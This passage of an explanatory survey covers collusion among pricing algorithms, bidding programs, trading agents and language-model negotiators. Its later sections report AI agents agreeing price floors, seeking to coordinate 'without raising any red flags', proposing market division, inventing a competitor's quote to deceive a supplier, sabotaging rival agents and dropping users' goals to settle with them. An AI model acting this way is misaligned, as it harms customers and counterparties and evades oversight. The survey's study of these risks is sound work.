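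The leader earned less than its followers. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and by charging six cents less DeepSeek earned a Δ of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Keppo and colleagues saw a similar split between leader and follower in a run with a large and a small DeepSeek model. The larger model held prices steady at first, and the smaller one came to follow it. The larger model then moved to 1.75, just under the smaller one's 1.80.

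Lee's estimates of how mixing models changes Δ are uncertain, and most would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. The clearest result is that a market with one firm of each kind is less collusive than the average single-model market. Still, half of the runs in that mixed market ended with profits above the near-competitive range.

### Do the agents punish a price cut?

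Punishment is central to the theory, and it is the part that language models fit worst. In Lee's markets after period 30, agents that a rival had newly undercut lowered their own price in the next period 18% of the time for Claude, 22% for Gemini, 30% for GPT and 31% for DeepSeek. Yet cheating is tempting in this market. With 100 buyers, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 20 to 34 and leaves each rival with 8.

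The anchoring agent that held 0.36 while its rival repeatedly undercut it did not retaliate either. Both results agree with the mild responses that Fish and colleagues measured in GPT-4. None of this evidence is as good as a forced-deviation test with a large price cut. The agent with raw histories did give up its high price against the faster learner that stayed just below it, but only after about 200 periods.

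Lee's data suggest that agents stop experimenting, which could explain why they don't cheat more even if cheating goes mostly unpunished. After period 30, Gemini agents changed their price in only 8% of periods and Claude agents in 3%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the firms settled at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, although any firm would have gained by cutting its price. A Q-learning program that explores too little can get stuck in much the same way.

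The same kind of model can punish severely in another setting. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, choosing between two labelled options, against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, much as grim trigger prescribes. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When such a model sets prices, it barely reacts to a rival's price cut of a few cents, possibly because a small cut doesn't look like a defection.

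### Repeated dilemmas: endings, partners and payoffs

Prisoner's dilemmas can also test predictions that the pricing experiments leave out. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive releases, while Google's rose from 8% to 57%.

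The agents knew that the game lasted ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when no punishment could follow, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Only GPT-5 nano matched the full prediction, almost always defecting from the start, but it may defect even in games with no known end.

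In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models always defected when they played a dilemma only once. Repeating the game made them cooperate, but cooperation fell sharply when their partners changed, as theory predicts. Contracts sustained cooperation better than showing agents a new partner's record, as did having a third party choose the players' moves.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern for models including Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi. People's cooperation rate fell from 56% with a fixed partner to 29% with changing ones. Among the models, the largest drop was five percentage points, Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%, and Qwen always cooperated. The prospect of meeting a partner again did not seem to make these models more cooperative.

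**Incentives.** Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o six one-shot dilemmas in which one player moves first. As first mover it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Two of the games had the same reward for mutual cooperation, but in the second the payoff for cooperating alone dropped from 20 to 10 and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 80 to 90. People's first-move cooperation fell from 43% to 30%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 98%. Trust could explain this, because GPT-4o expected about two thirds of players to return cooperation, which gave cooperating first the higher expected payoff in both games. But it also cooperated 98% of the time when the other player had already cooperated and defecting was certain to pay more. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost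 never cooperated.

Excessive cooperation may contribute to high prices. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another, the "moral" copy, to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. In a pricing game between two firms, both copies charged less than the original GPT-4o. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the competitive price and the moral copy charged even less. The moral copy's low prices suggest that cooperativeness isn't the only cause of high prices. Training on games with explicit payoffs may have made both copies follow their objective more closely.

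**Units.** Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change how agents play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this with five commercial models, ten scales and five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, however, raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 had no effect on GPT-4o. Neither study tested the effect of subtracting a fixed sum from every payoff.

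Behaviour in these games is an uncertain guide to behaviour in markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that models' training text probably included the prisoner's dilemma, that small changes in framing can alter their choices, and that they may recognise a test. GPT-5 nano cooperated least of the 25 models in Affonso's dilemmas, but in Lee's markets its prices drifted above the monopoly level. GPT-5 mini cooperated only 6% of the time in the dilemmas, but two patient copies of it charged 2.31 in the test market.

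### The predictions compared

The table gives more weight to pricing experiments than to dilemmas where both exist.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient agents sustain higher prices | Supported | Holds for DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini, though GPT-5 mini's price levels don't fit |
| 2. Agents punish price cuts enough to deter them | Mostly contradicted | Agents let most late undercuts pass; GPT-4 did punish in dilemmas; forced-deviation tests are missing |
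| 3. More firms mean less collusion | Mixed | Three agents charged more than two; four and five charged less |
| 4. The less patient agent limits the price | Mixed | The price fell, but stayed above the limit |
| 5. Hiding prices lowers them | Supported | Holds in both market types; price wars caused by random demand remain untested |
| 6. A known end brings defection | Mixed | Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round; Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did not |
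| 7. Cooperation is weaker among strangers | Mixed | True of the models in *CoopEval*, but not of several others |
| 8. A riskier first move reduces cooperation | Not supported, on thin evidence | GPT-4o cooperated just as often when the risk rose, though by its own expectations cooperating still paid |
| 9. Messages make collusion easier | Not tested here | The pricing agents could not talk to each other |
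| 10. The same set-up can lead to different prices | Supported | Half of the all-DeepSeek runs settled near the competitive price and half well above it |
| 11. Units and fixed sums don't matter | Contradicted for units | Scale changed cooperation in five commercial models; fixed sums remain untested |

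## Do agents collude when they bid or trade?

Colluding bidders, unlike colluding sellers, try to keep prices down. Programs already do most of the bidding for online advertising. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) cites an estimate that automated auctions accounted for more than 90% of spending on digital display ads in 2022. The same advertisers may meet in thousands of these auctions a day, which gives them many chances to learn to keep their bids low.

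### Two ways to set the price

Suppose two advertisers each value an ad slot at $1.00 and can bid in steps of 5 cents. One bids $0.60 and the other $0.40.

- In a **first-price auction**, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The winner pays $0.60 and makes a profit of $0.40. A bid of $0.45 would also have won, and would have earned $0.55.
- In a **second-price auction**, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. The winner pays $0.40 and makes $0.60. Any higher bid would have earned exactly the same.

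A bidder in a first-price auction wants to win by as little as possible, while in a second-price auction it can safely bid close to its full value, whatever its rival does. If two bidders meet only once, both bid $0.95, the highest bid that still leaves a profit, in either format. With ties broken at random, each earns 2.5 cents on average. If both bid $0.05 instead, each earns an average of 47.5 cents, and the seller gets 5 cents for the slot.

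Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, calculated how patient bidders must be to keep bids that low. If any higher bid triggers permanent competitive bidding, the critical discount factor δ* is 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. The format hardly matters in that case, but it matters more if the bidders take turns to win. Taking turns requires a δ of about 0.62 in a first-price auction with very small bid steps. It requires almost no patience in a second-price auction, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid $0.95 and still pay only its rival's $0.05, while a rival that took the slot out of turn would have to pay $0.95. In theory, then, collusion is easier in second-price auctions.

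### Q-learning bidders

Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite in simulations. For each auction format, they ran 1,000 simulations in which two Q-learning programs with a δ of 0.99 bid in a million auctions. The programs learned only whether they had won and what they had earned, and had no record of earlier auctions. In the second-price auction they ended up bidding $0.95. In the first-price auction the seller received $0.24 on average, though the figure varied a lot between runs. The $0.24 average corresponds to a profit gain Δ of about 0.8, close to what Q-learning programs achieved in the standard pricing market.

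Programs that keep no record of past bids can't punish a rival for them. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the incentive to outbid a rival by only one step. If both programs bid $0.30, each earns $0.35 on average.

1. One program tries $0.35, wins every time and earns 65 cents, so it switches to that bid.
2. The other now wins nothing at $0.30. It tries other bids until it, too, arrives at $0.35.
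3. Each wins half the time again but earns only 32.5 cents.
4. The first program's entry for $0.30 still reflects the better days, so it goes back. With some luck the other tries a lower bid at about the same time, and both return to $0.30 or less.

If two programs both bid $0.95 in a first-price auction and one tries a lower bid, the other gains by coming down to one step above it. This is much like the spontaneous coupling that keeps memoryless pricing programs at high prices. In a second-price auction, the other program already pays the lower amount, so it has no reason to follow.

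The researchers also tested whether second-price auctions are more competitive simply because one bid is best whatever the rival does, which is easy to learn. They removed that advantage by making the winner pay a mixture of the two bids, and the programs still competed fully as long as the runner-up's bid made up most of the price. Second-price bidders that started with low bids also returned to the highest bids with enough exploration. Their bids stayed low only when the researchers built in an artificial push towards lower bids.

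Announcing the winning bid after each first-price auction made the programs compete, and bids rose almost to the competitive level. A program given the winning bid can calculate what every other bid would have earned and update its whole table at once. When its rival has moved to $0.35, it calculates that $0.30 would have won nothing, so it stops overvaluing that bid. Google made a similar change in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions to a first-price format and began telling bidders the minimum bid they would have needed to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could help bidders collude if their programs stored recent bids and reacted to them.

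### Does the format really matter?

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids but found that they depended on the starting entries, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set above anything a program could earn. When the entries started at zero and the programs kept exploring at a constant rate, two Q-learning programs reached competitive bids. Lowering δ to 0.25 also brought bids closer to the competitive level. Most of the low bids disappeared when a Q-learning program faced a different kind of algorithm.

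Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of the market and the programs together in 1,024 simulations. For an item worth 1, average revenue was 0.82 in first-price auctions and 0.81 in second-price auctions. Starting entries made almost no difference, which seems to contradict Bichler and colleagues. The reason may be that Rawat's programs bid at random more often. They began by bidding at random and reduced their rate of random bids to 1% over most of the run, so they had many chances to correct a bad starting entry. The programs in the original experiment bid at random only 2.5% of the time at first and almost never after 50,000 auctions.

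Most bidding software on the large ad platforms spreads a fixed budget over many auctions, which is not how Q-learning works. When Rawat simulated software of this kind, first-price auctions brought in more revenue than second-price ones, so advice based on Q-learning could lead auctioneers to choose the format that earns them less.

Auction revenue can also be low without collusion. Advertisers often judge their bidding agents by the return on each dollar spent instead of total profit. Bichler and colleagues show that fully competitive bidders with this goal pay less in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. An ad exchange may therefore lose revenue after switching to first-price auctions even if bidders aren't colluding.

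### Language-model bidders

Fish and colleagues also ran first-price auctions with GPT-4, in which two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments "and thus higher profits (when you win)", while the other included a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. The prompts were otherwise the same. They ran 12 markets of 300 auctions with each prompt.

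| Reminder in the prompt | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Seller's revenue, as a share of the item's value | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bids cost less | 11.5% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% | 99% | 0.01 |

The seller thus lost almost a quarter of the item's value or almost nothing, depending on one sentence in the prompt. But the reminder about lower bids fairly directly suggests bidding less, so the result is weaker evidence of spontaneous collusion than the high prices in the pricing experiments.

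The agents knew the minimum bid they would have needed to win. This information made Q-learning programs compete, but it wasn't enough to make the agents with the first prompt do so. Fish and colleagues didn't test whether these agents would have bid even less without it, or whether a second-price auction would have prevented the low bids. The data are from March 2024, and newer models may bid differently.

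### Dividing up the items

Bidders can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that could bid on three search keywords: the first advertiser's brand name, the second's, and a neutral term. An ad always got a click when it appeared under the advertiser's own brand name, 60% of the time under the neutral term, and 20% of the time under the rival's brand name. A click was worth a random amount between 1 and 2 to each advertiser. Each keyword had its own second-price auction with a minimum price of 1 per click.

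Two advertisers each used a Q-learning program to choose which of three keywords to bid on: its own brand, the other's brand and a neutral keyword. The program automatically bid the full value of a click. A bidder never pays more than a click is worth to it, so entering all three auctions is always at least as good as entering fewer. Yet in 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand. They competed only for the neutral keyword, and each earned 0.6 per round instead of 0.3. An advertiser then paid the minimum of 1 for a click on its own brand, compared with an average of 1.33 when both bid.

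The second-price rule did not prevent collusion here because the programs colluded over which auctions to enter, not how much to bid. Again, they did not use punishment as a strategy. Sometimes one program entered the other's auction, the other responded by bidding on everything, and both earned less until spontaneous coupling drew them back to the divided market. More than half of the runs ended with both programs bidding on everything, so collusion is possible but far from certain.

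### Traders who hold back

In securities markets, a trader who knows more than others faces a similar temptation to compete too hard. Suppose a share trades at $100 and two speculators know that it is really worth $110. Every unit they buy pushes the price up by $1, so heavy buying gives away what they know and uses up their profit. In this simplified market, the possibilities are:

| | Units each buys | Price | Profit of each |
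|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 | $106.67 | $11.1 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 | $105 | $12.5 |
| Only one holds back | 2.5 and 3.75 | $106.25 | $9.4 and $14.1 |

Two trading agents both gain if they limit how much they buy, but each would earn more by buying extra while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price also stays further from the share's true value, so other investors learn less from it.

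Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) study a richer version in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In every period, several speculators learn an asset's value and place orders. "Noise traders" buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and the speculators can't see their orders in advance. Other investors buy more when the price is low but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker stands ready to trade with everyone and sets the price. It tries to keep the price close to the asset's value without holding too much of the asset. Q-learning programs play the speculators and the market maker.

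The speculators never see each other's orders, so they infer cheating from the price, as in the Green–Porter model of price wars. In the example, a price of $106.25 instead of $105 is evidence that somebody bought too much, provided noise traders seldom move the price that much. The others can then punish the cheating by trading aggressively themselves, which lowers everyone's profit.

Dou and colleagues show that this works only under two conditions. Noise trading must be low, because otherwise the price reveals too little about the speculators' orders. The price must also be fairly inefficient, meaning that it doesn't closely follow the asset's value. This happens when investors who ignore news have a large influence on the price. Otherwise the speculators' own orders move the price so much that there is little profit to protect. In simulations that met both conditions, the programs learned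 to hold back, and large price deviations set off aggressive trading. The programs sustained more collusion when there were fewer of them or when they were more patient, as theory predicts.

Where noise is high or prices are efficient, the theory rules out this kind of punishment, and the programs failed to learn it. They still earned more than they would under competition, because bad luck and good luck affect the table differently, which biases their learning.

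Suppose noise traders move the price in the example up or down by $5, and one speculator buys 3.75 units while the other buys 2.5. If the noise traders buy, the price rises to $111.25 and the first speculator loses $4.7. If they sell, the price is $101.25 and the first speculator gains $32.8. The average gain of $14.1 is higher than the $12.5 from holding back. But after an unlucky first attempt, the program rates aggressive buying poorly and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't correct the error. After a lucky first attempt, it buys aggressively again and soon learns the true average. Over time, the programs discard too many aggressive strategies. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls this "over-pruning" and labels the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

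Noise thus weakens the first mechanism and strengthens the second. A regulator could stop the punishment by making orders harder to infer from prices, but the speculators could still make excess profits. Under both mechanisms, collusion makes prices less informative and the market less liquid, which raises trading costs for others.

### Agents that plan ahead

Agents can also profit together by trading aggressively rather than holding back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators that work out how today's trades will affect later prices. Their market includes "positive-feedback" investors, who buy when prices have risen and sell when they have fallen. Other traders have limited means to bet against a mispriced asset. The speculators can buy heavily together, wait for the feedback investors to push the price up further, and then sell to them.

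Collusion among speculators to create and burst a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator has a reason to break the plan, for example by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, punishing a speculator that didn't play its part is difficult. Yet in simulations, programs trained by reinforcement learning with a planning component discovered such schemes without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then burst them. According to Goldstein's summary, the coordinated selling leads to a crash-like fall, and prices become more volatile.

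The simulations show that such schemes are possible, but they don't show that any trading firm's software uses them. A bubble is also poor evidence of such a scheme. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders expect recent price movements to continue, and that their markets showed bubble patterns known from experiments with people. Such traders might become the feedback investors whom others exploit.

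### Which pricing results carry over

The number of competitors matters in all of these markets. In Rawat's Q-learning simulations, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% of its average, far more than any change to the algorithm. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder, low bids became harder to sustain at a δ of 0.99 but returned at 0.999. As in pricing, collusion is also easier when all sides use the same program. Different algorithms mostly bid competitively against each other, and the speculators' learning bias produces excess profits only if their rivals use equally naive programs.

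The effect of information depends largely on the market's rules and on what the programs do with it. Language-model sellers charged less when they couldn't see each other's prices, but Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions competed harder when they learned the winning bid, because they used it to calculate the profit they had missed and couldn't react to their rival. The payment rule matters too. A seller of identical products wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible, just as a bidder in a first-price auction wants to win by as little as possible. Posted prices have no equivalent of the second-price rule, under which the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

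## What changes when agents can exchange offers and messages?

The pricing and bidding agents discussed so far could communicate only through their prices and bids. Negotiating agents exchange offers, and those built on language models can also argue, make promises and lie. Communication can help a buyer and a seller find a deal that benefits both, but it can also help rival sellers agree on a price at their customers' expense.

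### Splitting the gains from a deal

The snowboard from the first section is worth $40 to its owner and $90 to a colleague. Economists call the $50 difference the surplus, and the price determines how the two share it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers would split a surplus if they took turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, a number less than 1.

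Suppose the seller makes the first offer and δ is 0.9 for both. Let x be the share that a bargainer can keep when it is its turn to make an offer. If the buyer refuses, it makes the next offer and keeps x, which is worth 0.9x today. The seller therefore has to offer the buyer 0.9x and has no reason to offer more:

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1 ÷ 1.9 = 0.526

The buyer immediately accepts a price of $66.3, so the seller keeps $26.3 of the $50. If the two differ in patience, the one who offers first keeps a share equal to (1 − the other's δ) ÷ (1 − the product of the two δs).

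| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Seller's part of the $50 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $26.3 | $66.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | $25.1 | $65.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $35.7 | $75.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | $17.9 | $57.9 |

Making the first offer helps little here, and almost not at all when both sides are very patient, but a side gains a lot from being more patient than the other.

Bargaining never fails in Rubinstein's model because each side knows what the snowboard is worth to the other and how patient the other is. Real bargainers usually don't know these things, so they may hold out for a price the other side won't accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two values are private and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

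### How language models bargain

According to Hadfield and Koh, Yuan Deng and co-authors found in 2024 that language models' bargaining qualitatively matched Rubinstein's predictions. Other early experiments found large departures from an even split. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Claude 2 models bargain with one another, 60 times for each pairing and order of play. In one game, an object cost the seller 40 to make and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each agent knew only its own figure, and they had ten turns to agree. Delay did not reduce either side's payoff, so patience gave neither an advantage.

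For most pairs, the average price was below the even split of 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and leaving the seller 1 of the 20 units of surplus. As a seller, it did no better than the other models. Some of the low prices were errors, because GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to sell at in a fifth of its games of this kind.

In a second game, one agent held $100 and had to agree with the other on how to split it within eight turns, or both got nothing. The agent with the money nearly always kept more than half, unless it was GPT-3.5. Claude 2.1 kept over $60 on average against every opponent, partly because the Claude models opened with offers about $10 lower than the GPT models did.

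Agents that can exchange offers and messages do not always reach a deal. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in negotiations over goods such as cameras and drones, always starting from a price above what the buyer was willing to pay. As buyers, the models reached a deal in 70% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 88% (GPT-3.5) of negotiations. Most models agreed more often with a seller from the same developer. When the seller had a bad reputation, GPT-4o mini reached a deal only 56% of the time.

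### The first number and the first offer

People who negotiate tend to settle closer to the first number mentioned, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Oh and colleagues tested models for it by changing the seller's opening price for a camera, and then by letting the buyer name the first price. The table shows the average price each model paid.

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
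|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

About a third of the $30 difference in the opening price carried over into the final price. Two of the three models paid less when they made the first offer, while Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more. The effect need not be a mistake, since a buyer that doesn't know the seller's costs could reasonably take a high opening price as a sign of high costs. But a seller that knows this can open high whatever its costs are.

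Agents that shop among many sellers seem to have a cruder weakness: they favour the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace, built by Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. All the models tested there showed this bias strongly, which gave a fast response an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of better quality. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when search worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew. If customers' agents take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

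### Does a stronger model get a better deal?

Anthropic ran a hidden experiment on this question in its office market, Project Deal. Four versions of the market ran in parallel with the same 69 employees. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

Anthropic estimates that for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

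The people with the weaker agent didn't notice, and an owner who can't tell that an agent bargains badly has no reason to replace it. People with Haiku rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals.

A general-purpose language model is not necessarily the best negotiator, though. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to move goods. Nine specialised programs played on both sides, and every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. The simplest program opened with an ambitious price, made ever smaller concessions, and accepted any offer above a threshold that fell as time ran out. Others searched through possible future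 moves, calculated the offer with the highest expected value, imitated a stronger negotiator or learned by trial and error.

A matching procedure then assigned each shipper at most one carrier, favouring the lowest agreed price for shippers and the highest for carriers. An agent could therefore negotiate a very good price and still lose the deal to a rival.

The researchers also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Against the two strongest specialised programs, one that calculated expected values and one that imitated, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. The best of them, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit among the shippers, but the difference could have been due to chance. A DeepSeek model of the same size was matched in only 2.5% of negotiations, because it kept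 hitting the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single workstation. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the result applies mainly to cheap models that a firm might run on its own machines.

The specialised programs had weaknesses too. One had learned by trial and error in isolated one-to-one negotiations. It beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it won a match in 16% of negotiations, compared with 62% in a balanced market. A version trained against rivals won a match in more than 91% of negotiations in all three market conditions, but as a shipper it earned less than each of its eight rivals in two of them. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between its inputs in training and those in the tournament.

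### Sending a tougher agent

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by sending a representative who is unable or unwilling to give way. Suppose an ordinary agent accepts any price that leaves its owner better off, and two ordinary agents agree on $65 for the snowboard. A tough agent for the seller refuses anything below $80, and a tough agent for the buyer refuses to pay more than $50. The table lists the seller's gain first, then the buyer's.

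| | Buyer sends an ordinary agent | Buyer sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends an ordinary agent | $25, $25 | $10, $40 |
| Seller sends a tough agent | $40, $10 | $0, $0 |

Each owner earns $15 more by sending a tough agent if the other sends an ordinary one. If both send tough agents, they reach no deal and lose the $50. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a tough agent is an ordinary one, so each owner wants to be the first to commit to a tough agent. If neither can see what the other has chosen, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a tough agent 60% of the time. Then 36% of negotiations fail, and each owner earns $16 on average, instead of the $25 each would earn if both sent ordinary agents.

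Owners have always faced this problem with human representatives, but they had to choose from the people available. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents could make it worse, because an owner can choose an agent's preferences much more freely. They also note that programs might read each other's source code, which people can't do. This matters because toughness only works if the other side knows about it. A buyer's agent that doesn't know about the $80 floor may hold out for $65 until the talks fail.

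So far, telling agents to be tough has done little to raise their payoffs. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent in the game over $100. It got the larger share in 82% of the games with a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more games ended with neither side getting anything. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by up to 20%, although in theory desperation weakens a bargainer. A model trained to be helpful may give in to pleading more readily than to threats.

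In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their opening prices, which were about $26 higher, explain nearly all of that difference. An instruction in a prompt is a much weaker commitment than a price limit the agent cannot break, and neither experiment tested agents with such limits against each other.

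A language-model agent can also improve its bargaining position by lying about its alternatives. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran a simulated vending business, made up a lower quote from a competing distributor and cited it to a supplier. If suppliers' agents learn to expect such lies, they may stop believing honest buyers as well.

### Rival sellers that can talk

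An agreement between rival sellers is explicit collusion. In theory, messages make it easier, and the best test is to run the same market with and without a message channel.

Neves and Bussmann (2026), who both work at Brazil's competition authority, did so in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* for a market with two sellers, a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. They told each agent to maximise its profit and encouraged it to explore prices actively. In the version with messages, the agents could also talk before each round about anything that might raise their profit. The table shows the two firms' median prices, with the average profit per firm in brackets. Each firm would earn 3,200 under competition and 3,600 at the monopoly price.

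| Model and language | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 (3,371) | 6.79 and 6.82 (3,085) |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 (3,557) | 4.95 and 5.44 (2,729) |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 (3,311) | 7.02 and 7.21 (3,099) |

In all three cases, the firms earned less with messages than without, and less than they would have under competition. Neves and Bussmann nevertheless present communication as strengthening coordination, and they write that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when it could send messages, but their own figures contradict this. Each case is a single run that they chose as representative, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

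In the English-language conversations, the agents tried to coordinate. In round 17 one asked whether the other had considered colluding on price, and they agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round. Later one wrote that "explicit collusion is off the table", and the other asked for ways to coordinate "without raising any red flags". Even so, prices took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive level.

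Newer models reach agreement faster. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets in which three to eight agents, each with the goal of maximising its own profit, sold the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

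Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Messages may therefore add little where sellers can see each other's prices. This fits the results of Fish and colleagues, whose agents reached high prices without exchanging messages. Anthropic reports neither the resulting profits nor how many markets it ran, so the size of the difference the channel made is unknown.

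Communication did not always help the agents, either. When they could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards.

The agent that warned of a price war also proposed dividing the market, offering to "coordinate who covers which niches". If sellers split up products or customers, each becomes a monopolist in its own part. Such a deal may be easier to police than a common price, because rivals can see a seller cheating as soon as it offers the wrong product. Claude Opus 5 made similar proposals to split products in Andon Labs' simulations, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Neither account shows that a division lasted or raised prices, so the evidence is weaker than for price floors.

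Anthropic's account also describes agents that sabotaged each other in a separate experiment unrelated to prices. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

Each agent soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. The agents locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

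Some of these truces involved bargaining. Mythos 5 agents proposed a performance contest between the languages, and the agent working in Rust looked for neutral-sounding criteria on which Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. A firm may not get what it wanted if its agent can settle with a rival's agent in this way.

### Price cartels among simulated vending businesses

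In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, each agent has its own business, can email its rivals, and has to end with as much money as possible. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that a Claude model formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier versions had.

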